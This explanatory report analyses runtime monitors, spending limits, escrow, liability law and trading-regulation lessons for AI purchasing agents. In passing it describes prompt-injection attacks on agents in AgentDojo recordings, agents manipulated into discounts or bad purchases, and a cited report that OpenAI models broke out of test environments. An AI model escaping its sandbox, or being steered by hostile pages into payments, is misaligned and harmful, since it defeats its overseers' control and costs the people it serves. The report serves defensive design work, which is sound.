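Spending stays at least $300 below the $5,000 limit every week, but eight weeks together provide enough evidence for an alarm.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real theft. If weekly totals are independent and follow a normal distribution, a standard approximation gives these averages:

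| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting an extra $400 a week | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 2.3 years | 6.4 weeks | $2,500 |
| $1,600 | 6.5 years | 8.3 weeks | $3,300 |
| $2,000 | 18 years | 10.3 weeks | $4,100 |

Each extra $400 on the threshold adds about two weeks to the delay but nearly triples the time between false alarms. In practice, false alarms would be more common than in the table, because busy weeks tend to cluster.

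With a threshold of $2,000, the monitor would detect a theft of $1,000 a week after about three weeks. It would take about 38 weeks to detect a theft of $200 a week, and the firm would have lost $7,600 by then. A lower reference value would detect small thefts sooner but large ones later, if the firm adjusted the threshold to keep false alarms as rare as before.

If one supplier raises the price of paper by 1% a week, a CUSUM of the firm's total spending will take a long time to detect the change. A separate CUSUM for each supplier's prices would detect it much sooner. The normal level shouldn't be based on the most recent weeks, because a thief who increased the amounts slowly would then raise the normal level too.

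### Blocking before settlement and alerting afterwards

A monitor can block a suspect payment before it settles, or let it through and alert someone. Blocking a bad payment keeps the money from leaving, but blocking a legitimate one delays a purchase the firm wants.

Let p be the probability that a flagged payment is bad, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of delaying a good payment. Blocking is worth the cost if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which is the same as:

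p > c / (L + c)

If a bad payment costs $200 and a delay costs $2 of the manager's time, the firm should block any payment with more than about a 1% chance of being bad. When 0.9% of payments are bad, 46% of the example detector's alarms are real, so blocking is clearly right. When one payment in 10,000 is bad, 0.94% of alarms are real, and it would be slightly cheaper just to send an alert. If the office urgently needs toner and a delay costs $50, the threshold for blocking rises to 20%. The threshold also rises if the firm pays by card and expects to recover some of the money.

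The agent can spend its weekly budget in minutes, so an alert that someone reads an hour later won't prevent the loss unless a frequency limit has slowed the payments. The monitor could also freeze all payments when it raises an alarm and let a person decide whether to lift the freeze. The loss then no longer depends on how soon someone reads the alert, but each false alarm stops every purchase until someone responds.

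A monitor that follows the whole trace may be able to act before the harmful payment. Kekatos and colleagues tested a set of general rules on recordings of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks. In 52% of the attacks, the rules flagged an action before the harmful tool call, usually only one call earlier. In 18%, they flagged only the harmful call itself, so a monitor would have had to block that call to prevent the attack. In the other 30%, they flagged nothing. Because the attacks were recorded, the figures don't show how an agent would have reacted to a block.

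Blocking a payment also requires a quick decision. Rules like AgentSpec's take milliseconds, but a judge may need several seconds to read a long trace, and Stripe by default gives the firm's server only two seconds to answer a card charge. The judge should therefore finish before the agent uses the card, and the card's default rules should decline any charge the server doesn't answer in time, so that a slow monitor doesn't let payments through.

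### Missing records

A monitor can enforce a rule only if it receives the facts the rule mentions. Suppose a firm requires a manager's approval within the 24 hours before any payment to a new supplier. The monitor needs a record of each approval, the payment it covers and the time. Kekatos and colleagues found no approvals in any of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, and no timestamps in any of the three sets of recordings they examined, so rules like this one can't be tested on those recordings.

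Poor record-keeping is only part of the problem. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so they can't approve anything the agent does later. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations, the user gave permission before the agent made a change.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording 12 facts for each action, including the time, the recipient, the source of the information, any approval and the state of the system before and after. The software already has these facts when the agent calls a tool, so recording them adds little overhead.

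If a system records only completed payments and crashes just after sending $150, the monitor won't count the $150, and the agent may pay again after a restart. Zhang's system avoids this by recording the agent's intent before each external action. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear, the system marks it as unknown and doesn't repeat the action blindly.

Even complete records help only if a person or program checks them in time. In the OpenAI wallet case, 91 days passed before an audit of earlier runs found the unauthorised payment.

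## Payments that are authorised, within limits and still wrong

Even a monitor with complete records can only compare a payment with written rules or past spending, and a bad payment may be consistent with both. In Wagman's example of the family holiday, the flights for the wrong weekend were authorised, delivered and within the budget. The agent had also accepted a counteroffer without checked bags from the airline's agent.

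The purchasing agent could cause similar losses without reaching its $200 cap or its $5,000 budget:

| Loss | Example | Information a control would need |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice | Paper at a normal price that jams the office printer | Which paper the printer takes |
| Bad bargain | Paper for $76 that another supplier sells for $38 | Other suppliers' prices |
| Unneeded purchase | Toner when the cupboard holds six cartridges | Stock records |
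| Small payments that add up | Ten software subscriptions at $45 a month, three of them for the same job | A list of all subscriptions and their purposes |
| Many agents making the same trade | Agents at 500 firms order from one supplier on the same morning, and its price rises | Other firms' orders |

Losses like these can exceed those from a theft. If the agent overpaid by an average of $2 per payment, the firm would lose $10,400 a year, more than twice what a thief could take by emptying the weekly budget once. A CUSUM detects changes from the normal level of spending, so it would miss overpayments that began on the agent's first day.

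### Position, badges and descriptions

Shopping agents can make poor choices even when nobody attacks them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed an agent eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, with random positions and badges and small random changes to prices, ratings and review counts. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025.

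All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, as a buyer would want, but a product's position also had a large effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, a product with an estimated 4.5% chance of selection in the bottom right corner would have about a 25% chance in the middle of the top row. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a 10% chance of selection to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

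For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. A supplier in the top row could therefore charge the purchasing agent about $76 for paper and be as likely to get the order as a supplier in the bottom row charging $38. These figures come from a statistical model fitted to the agents' choices. Allouah and colleagues did not run a comparable test with human shoppers.

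Sellers can take advantage of such preferences with honest descriptions, which a filter for hostile text would not catch. In another test, an AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

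The firm's policy engine would have passed all these purchases. A monitor could catch some of them if it read the same listings and flagged any order that cost much more than the cheapest product meeting the request. This would work for printer paper, where one box is much like another, but it would raise many false alarms for office chairs.

An auditor could also measure an agent's preference for certain positions by shuffling the listings, but the result may not last. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. Newer models may do better in some respects. Claude Opus 5 resisted nearly all the false product claims in the AP2 tests by Louck and colleagues, but those tests didn't measure the effect of position.

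### Markets with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft where sellers use agents too. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays.

They score a purchase by what the customer gains from it:

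U = V × F − P

V is what the order is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is set at twice the average price. If the paper a purchasing agent buys normally costs $40, V is $80, so the right paper gives the firm a gain of $42 at $38 and only $4 at $76. The wrong paper at $38 gives a loss of $38. A spending limit restricts only P, but whether the money was well spent also depends on V and F.

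When the agents started with the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With ordinary search, returning 100 businesses instead of three reduced the customers' total gain by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 4% with GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

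The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but GPT-4.1 in the contractor market chose the first offer only about 4.5 times as often as the third, which it chose 13.3% of the time. Taking the first offer costs nothing if the others are no better. But if suppliers learn that speed wins orders, they have less reason to compete on price.

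A monitor could refuse payment until the agent had received three offers, because the trace shows how many have arrived. It would also need to compare them, or the agent could wait for all three and still accept the first. The rule would delay every purchase and make little sense for a $5 box of pens.

The simulation uses invented businesses, and its agents don't learn from past purchases, whereas a real firm would probably stop ordering from a supplier that had disappointed it.

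### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* shows how an agent can lose money through the prices it sets as well as the payments it makes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with its customers, Anthropic employees, through the office's messaging system. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

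The shop lost money. Its worst loss came when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost. Customers also talked it into discounts and free items. When one offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. A payment monitor can't detect a missed profit like that, because there is no payment to check.

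For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, improved the agent's tools and opened shops in New York and London. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the agent research the price and delivery time before it quoted them. The stock system was also changed to show what the agent had paid for each item. Anthropic made several changes at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

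Another change required a second agent, which Anthropic called the CEO, to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO agent refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the CEO agent used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

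Both agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the January price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound. One side would have paid the other only the difference between that price and the actual January price. If onions had risen to $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60, well below the purchasing agent's $200 cap. An employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

In the second phase, the agent had no way to pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. But a check on outgoing payments doesn't cover discounts, refunds and store credits, which reduce the money coming in. A checkout rule blocking any price below cost would have kept the shop from selling the cubes at a loss, though it might still have been left with cubes that nobody wanted.

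Employees tried to trick the agent in both phases, which makes the shop a harder test than most offices. The reports are also Anthropic's accounts of its own models.

### Why checks on single payments miss sequences

The loss on the metal cubes came from the relationship between two transactions, and most wallet controls don't allow rules about such relationships. InfoQ makes this criticism of Cloudflare's planned wallets, calling their controls a budget rather than a policy. Firms often want rules that cover several actions together, such as a ban on paying two sellers for the same thing within an hour, or a requirement that the agent look up a seller in an approved catalogue before it pays.

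A weekly budget does count earlier payments, but only their total. Suppose the purchasing agent takes out the ten subscriptions at $45 a month over ten weeks. Each new subscription uses less than 1% of the weekly budget. By the end, the firm is committed to $5,400 a year, more than the agent may spend in a week. The consultancy Thoughtworks adds that ten permitted purchases can make a firm dependent on one supplier or leave it with overlapping contracts. These commitments may not show up as spending until the firm tries to change supplier.

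Small budgets for many agents add up too. Cloudflare gives the example of $100 a week for each employee to spend on AI services. In a firm with 200 employees, that would authorise more than $1 million a year without any agent exceeding its limit. Help Net Security reports that Cloudflare also plans to alert administrators to unusual spending, but waste that recurs every week wouldn't stand out as unusual.

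Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *SoK* concludes that the most damaging campaigns often build up through steps that each look plausible. Its examples include repeatedly negotiating slightly better terms from an agent and gradually distorting the prices the agent relies on. *SoK* calls for measures that work over days or weeks. Its conclusion about damage rests partly on constructed scenarios, so it is a judgement about risk rather than a count of losses.

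### Many agents making the same trade

If 10,000 customers each let an agent trade up to $500, and all the agents react to one news story by selling the same share, they can sell $5 million of it within minutes. The price may fall before most of them have sold. Every agent has stayed within its limit, and no customer's monitor has the data to detect the problem.

Agents may act alike because many run on the same few models. *SoK* warns that someone who understands their shared habits could publish false news to set off such a sale. The shopping experiments give some evidence of shared habits. Out of eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same one 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler received no orders. Allouah and colleagues found that the Gemini update shifted purchases substantially between products. If many buyers'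 agents used that model, suppliers would suddenly gain or lose orders.

*SoK* recommends market-wide trading halts and a mix of models in large groups of agents. A halt also stops people who have good reasons to sell, and a mix of models means more versions to test. The purchasing firm can do little about other firms' agents, but it could set a price ceiling for each product to stop its own agent from buying during a sudden rise.

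### Totals by supplier and purpose

A firm can catch some cumulative losses by keeping separate totals for each supplier and each purpose. A runtime monitor with these more detailed records can block a payment before the money leaves. With a monthly total for software, the subscriptions would stand out long before the tenth.

Somebody has to assign a purpose to each payment. A misled agent could record a gift card as stationery, so the firm should take the category from the supplier's product code, where it can, instead of from the agent.

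Separate limits for each category also block more honest purchases. Suppose the agent's 100 weekly payments are split evenly among ten independent categories. Each category averages $400 a week, with a standard deviation of √10 × $40, or about $126. If each limit is set 2.5 standard deviations above the average, as the firm's overall budget is, it would be about $716. Honest purchases would exceed at least one of these limits in about 6% of weeks, compared with 0.6% for the overall budget. The ten limits also add up to about $7,160, so the firm would still need the $5,000 budget to cap total spending.

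### Delayed settlement and escrow

Delayed settlement gives the buyer time to notice a mistake. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposes a scheme in which agents receive a service first and pay later, which leaves time for disputes and lets many small purchases be combined into a single charge. In its trial of paid access for web crawlers, Cloudflare bills each crawler's operator once at the end of the day.

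With escrow, a third party holds the money until the goods or services have passed a check. *SoK* describes the Agent Commerce Protocol from Virtuals, which runs a platform for AI agents. Two agents agree on terms, and the buyer's money goes into escrow. An evaluator agent checks what the seller delivers, and the protocol then releases or returns the money. This combines a runtime control (the hold) with something like a small audit of each delivery.

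The evaluator can also cause losses. *SoK* warns that a seller might bribe or secretly control it. Suggested safeguards include a deposit that a dishonest evaluator would forfeit and a randomly chosen panel instead of a single evaluator.

Escrow also ties up money. If the firm spent $4,000 a week and each payment stayed in escrow for two weeks, about $8,000 would be held at any time, and some suppliers would probably charge more to make up for the delay. Escrow wouldn't have helped with the holiday booking either, because the evaluator compares the delivery with the agreed terms, and the airline supplied exactly the flights the agent had ordered. The family would have needed a right to cancel and enough time to notice the wrong dates.

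### Reviewing the results of purchases

The firm can review a random sample of purchases to check whether the office needed them and the price was fair. This is closer to an audit, although it uses live payments. It works better for overpayment than for rare frauds, because every sampled payment gives some information about the average overpayment.

Suppose the agent's overpayment per purchase has a standard deviation of $8, and a bookkeeper checks ten random purchases a week. After ten weeks, the average of 100 checks has a standard error of $8 / √100 = $0.80. If that average is $2, the 95% interval runs from about $0.40 to $3.60, which is enough to conclude that the agent overpays. By then it has made 1,000 payments and wasted about $2,000, but the firm can prevent further losses of about $10,400 a year.

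At ten minutes a purchase, the review takes 100 minutes a week. The bookkeeper also needs a saved copy of the offers the agent received, because prices on suppliers' pages may have changed since the purchase.

### Richer instructions

Better instructions could prevent some poor choices, as Wagman argues. They change the agent's behaviour but don't check it, so they are neither an audit nor a monitor. An audit can test how well the instructions work, and a monitor can enforce those that software can evaluate.

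The shopping experiments suggest that instructions fix only some problems. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position, its effect hardly changed. When they also told the agents to prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to price and less to the "Overall Pick" badge, but position still had some effect. The procedure in Anthropic's shop probably worked better because it required specific steps, such as looking up a price, rather than asking the agent to disregard something on the page.

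*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) combines instructions with a runtime check. A smaller model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, then decides whether they justify the purchase. If they don't, the software makes the shopping agent ask for confirmation. Because the smaller model never sees the shopper's standing instruction, a general request to buy without asking can't influence its decision. A misleading product description could still affect both models.

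No firm would want to apply all of these remedies to every purchase. Thoughtworks suggests matching the check to how easily the firm can reverse a purchase, how much it is worth and how uncertain the agent's choice is. The purchasing agent could then buy pens under fixed limits but would need a person's approval for a year-long contract, even at $45 a month.

### Who bears the loss

When these controls miss a bad purchase, the loss usually falls on the customer. The comparison site Finder reviewed the published terms of companies that offer trading agents:

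| Company | Who bears the risk of a bad trade | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer; Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit the agents | Separate account with its own funds, an alert for each trade |
| Public | The customer, who has to check the instructions and judge the strategy | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (through Composer) | The customer | The customer sets the rules and can test them on past prices |
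| Coinbase (Coinbase for Agents) | The customer | Separate account, limits on capital, assets and trade size |

Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. That may explain a bad trade, but under Robinhood's terms the customer still bears the loss. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer if a US brokerage fails and assets are missing, but it doesn't cover investment losses.

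According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms for purchases through ChatGPT Wallet make the merchant responsible for delivery and returns, and let buyers dispute card charges as usual. Card disputes mainly cover charges that the cardholder didn't authorise, goods that never arrived and goods that don't match their description, none of which applies to the holiday flights.

In the United States, the law on unauthorised payments probably wouldn't help the family. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone else started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. Under its official commentary, if a consumer gives a card to a relative or co-worker who then spends more than agreed, the consumer bears the whole loss unless they had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised.

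The commentary is about people, but a court that applied the same reasoning to an agent would leave the family with the loss. If a hostile page made the agent pay a thief, the family could argue that the thief started the transfer, but the bank could reply that the family had given the agent access to the account. Federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. An agent that the cardholder connected to the card would probably have such authority.

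Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. If the payer didn't, the provider normally has to refund the payment, and the payer bears at most €50 of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The provider has to prove that the payer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough. A signed mandate would be stronger evidence, and would help the provider if the agent had chosen badly within the mandate's conditions, or the payer if the agent had gone beyond them.

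PSD2 also allows refunds of some authorised payments. A payer can ask for one within eight weeks if the payment went through the seller, the authorisation didn't state the exact amount, and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. This might help a consumer whose agent had open-ended permission to buy and accepted an extreme price, but not one whose agent booked a fairly priced flight on the wrong date.

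Wagman would settle liability in advance, for example by assigning each loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. She points to the card industry, which made businesses without chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards and so gave them a strong reason to upgrade. Under her approach, the company that provides a shopping agent would probably bear losses from the agent's tendency to choose from the top row, because it can test for this once on behalf of all its users. The user would bear losses from a vague instruction. Many cases would be harder to decide, such as a clear instruction that one model follows and another misreads.

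She also wants providers to owe users a duty of loyalty. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but a provider that earned money from merchants could profit when its agent chose a more expensive product. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, a "Sponsored" label reduced a 10% chance of selection to between 8% and 9%. That penalty is small compared with the benefit of the top-row position that a seller might buy with the advertisement.

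The purchasing firm has less legal protection than the family. Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, and PSD2 lets businesses and their payment providers agree to drop several of its protections. If the agent pays $76 for $38 paper and the supplier delivers it, the firm bears the extra $38 unless the supplier accepts a return or the firm's contract with the agent's provider covers it.

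## How financial regulation and AI law combine testing with live controls

Besides determining who bears a loss, the law sometimes requires controls that might prevent it. Regulators have the most experience with such controls in algorithmic trading, where computer programs determine when to buy or sell securities, at what price and in what quantity. For decades, these programs have spent money without a person approving each order, and they have sometimes failed.

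### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software installation cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital over $460 million. Knight then accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

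Knight used a program called a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In the last days of July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the router, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete. Knight didn't test Power Peg again after the change. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the first orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept sending orders.

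The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own. Its staff had no procedure for such an incident and left the router connected while they looked for the cause. They also removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

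According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have found the missed server, and a test in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped. More tests of the new code probably wouldn't have found the problem, because that code worked. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

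An auditor of the purchasing agent should therefore examine the copy the firm actually runs, including any old payment tool the agent can still call. An auditor who looks only at existing controls may also fail to notice that one is missing. Knight's compliance review in 2011 listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked, but it didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

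### What an automatic limit would have saved

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales, and Knight lost about 7% of that. If the positions grew at a steady rate and the percentage loss was the same at any size, an automatic limit would have had these effects:

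| Limit on unwanted positions | Time to reach it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Less than a second | About $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | About $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | About $35 million |
| None | 45 minutes of trading | About $460 million |

A firm-wide limit would have had to leave room for ordinary trading, so the lower rows are more realistic for it. Losses would also have been somewhat higher than the table shows, because some orders would already have been on their way to exchanges when the limit took effect. If the router had taken ten seconds to stop after reaching a $2 million limit, the positions would have grown to nearly $27 million and the loss to about $1.8 million. Even so, a limit would have prevented most of the loss without anyone needing to know what Power Peg was.

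The router also had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. A similar check would suit the purchasing agent. If the office manager has asked for one box of paper and the agent requests a third payment for paper, the policy engine can refuse it even if almost all of the week's budget remains.

### The US market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule intended to prevent such losses. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. These brokers must have controls to block orders that would exceed the customer's credit limit or the broker's capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier orders.

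The broker has to check these things before an order reaches the market. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the staff's views, says the checks must be automatic if any electronic system is involved in the trade. With limited exceptions, the broker alone must control them. A broker that uses separate systems for different exchanges has to coordinate them, for the same reason that several purchasing agents need a shared ledger.

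Under the rule, the broker chooses its own limits and should be able to explain why each one meaningfully reduces its exposure. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC said this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying the controls themselves.

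The rule's specific requirements concern live orders and don't include testing new software. The SEC (2013) still found that Knight had breached the rule's general duty to manage risk, partly because it lacked adequate procedures for installing code. In the first case the SEC had brought under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, less than 3% of what it had already lost.

The rule applies to every order, whether a person or a program creates it, so it covers orders from AI agents. But its financial limits are meant to control the broker's exposure. If a customer's agent sells shares because of a false news story, the broker has no reason under these limits to stop the order, provided it is of normal size and within the customer's credit.

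### The EU rules on algorithmic trading

European rules require testing and runtime controls together. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Most of its main requirements have a close equivalent for the purchasing agent:

| Requirement for a trading firm | Equivalent for the purchasing agent |
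|---|---|
| Test the algorithm before use, in an environment separate from live trading | Trials in a sandbox |
| Test again after a substantial change | New trials after a change of model |
| Set limits on the price, value and number of orders | The $200 cap, the $5,000 budget and a frequency limit |
| Count every order towards the limits as soon as it is sent | A reservation for each payment under way |
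| Disable a strategy after a set number of repeats, until a designated person restarts it | A freeze after a burst of payments |
| Monitor trading live, with alerts within five seconds | An alert to someone who can stop the agent |
| Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once (the kill function) | A way to cancel the agent's cards and pending payments |
| Assess the systems and controls every year | A yearly audit |

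Several of these requirements could have reduced Knight's loss, and the rule on repeated executions would probably have helped most because it stops the program without waiting for a person. At Knight's average rate, the unwanted positions would have grown by about $12 million in the five seconds before an alert was due. The kill function cancels only orders that haven't been carried out, so a firm that uses it still owns whatever it has already bought.

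The person in charge of the algorithm has to monitor it, and so does a risk-control function that doesn't report to that person. The yearly self-assessment ends in a validation report. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report. The European Commission extended the assessment to algorithms that the firm bought, so the firm can't rely on the seller's tests alone.

The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors in February because their practices had diverged. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a firm should test again after any change that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk. Small updates count together, so a firm can't avoid new tests by splitting up a large change. ESMA also expects firms to consider their use of AI in their yearly assessment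 and to take account of the risks of generative AI when they design limits on orders.

### Trading programs and agents that read text

Conventional trading programs mostly receive prices, quantities and order messages in fixed fields. A tester can replay a past day's market data and then make conditions harder in a measurable way. The EU regulation, for example, requires firms to test with twice the highest number of messages and trades from the previous six months. Doubling the purchasing agent's volume to 200 payments a week would test its budget but wouldn't show how the agent reacts to a new kind of fraudulent e-mail.

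Prices are also easier to check in trading. Knight compared some of its orders with the best prices then available in the market. The purchasing agent could compare the price of printer paper with prices from recent purchases, but repairs to a particular office chair have no market price.

Knight's fault was also obvious from the number of trades, whereas a single $180 payment to a fake supplier isn't unusual. If a trading error gets through, exchanges can pause trading in a share or cancel some clearly mistaken trades. No comparable system covers bank transfers to suppliers.

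The difference is smaller for a trading program that uses a language model to read the news, because someone could mislead it with a false story. For both kinds of agent, the trading rules on limits and kill functions are a better model than the rules on testing, which give no help in choosing sample texts.

### Bank guidance after SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other US bank regulators, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how banks should validate their models. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and describes validation before first use and monitoring afterwards. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation is complete, but should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

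A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. If a bank ran the purchasing agent, the guidance would cover a conventional fraud-scoring model but not the language model or the policy engine.

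The guidance is not enforceable either. The regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that Singapore's financial regulator issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October, to take effect a year later. Banks will have to list payment agents in an inventory, assess their risks and show that the board oversees them.

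### Payment authentication

PSD2, a European payment law, normally requires a bank to check the payer live during an online payment, using two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a password; something the payer has, such as a phone; and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. The payer's approval must also be tied to the amount and the payee. If the payer approves $38 for a paper supplier and the amount changes to $380, the approval is no longer valid.

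The detailed rules date from 2018 and don't mention AI agents. An agent has no fingerprint, so a payment it prepares has to wait for a person unless an exemption applies. Several exemptions resemble spending limits:

- A bank may skip the check for an online payment of up to €30, but it has to ask again once such payments since the last check pass a total of €100 or a count of five.
- It may skip the check for a payee on the payer's trusted list. Adding a payee to the list requires the full check.
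- It may skip the check for payments through secure systems that only businesses can use, if the national regulator is satisfied with the security.

If the purchasing firm were in the EU, the first exemption would cover few of its payments, which average $40. The trusted list would be more useful, because the agent usually pays known suppliers. Like a signed mandate, though, authentication does not prevent overpaying, since a manager can correctly authenticate a payment for an overpriced chair.

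### Banks that block customers' agents

Some customers have avoided these questions by giving an agent their banking password. Large US banks now block outside agents from operating in customer accounts and making transactions, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). The banks' policies differ. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) covers four institutions. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) adds Bank of America to that list, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* adds Morgan Stanley.

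| Institution | Policy in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Doesn't let agents log in as customers; allows approved services to read account data |
| Citigroup | The same |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money, 10 to 20 times a week |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits until it has settled who is liable |
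| Wells Fargo | Allows agents, at the customer's own risk |

The security argument for blocking agents that log in with a customer's password is strong. The National Law Review explains that such an agent looks exactly like the customer. It has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. The bank therefore can't limit the agent to $200 without also limiting the customer. A separate login or card for the agent would let the bank set different limits for each.

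Banks also have a commercial reason to restrict agents, which could move customers' idle money into accounts that pay more interest. According to The Paypers, paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the agents' activity. The security concern may still be valid, but these facts are a reason to ask whether banks will offer agents a safe way to make payments or simply keep them out. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, and officials think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarification.

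The purchasing agent could still work under these policies if it paid with its own card, because the blocks apply to agents that log in to bank accounts.

Banks are also adding runtime controls to the agents they build themselves. After OpenAI models broke out of test environments in 2026, some banks limited how long their agents can work and kept passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters. They also prepared backup plans for an emergency shutdown. A bank that switches off an agent partway through a day's payments still has to complete the rest, so without a backup plan, staff may not dare to use the kill function.

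### The EU AI Act's two kinds of check

The EU's AI Act applies across industries and sets its heaviest requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. One of these requirements resembles a pre-deployment audit, and another resembles a runtime monitor.

The first is *conformity assessment*. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must establish that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without an outside auditor.

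The second is *post-market monitoring*. The provider has to collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use, and report serious incidents. This is slower than a runtime monitor for payments. It can reveal a pattern of bad decisions, but it isn't required to block individual ones.

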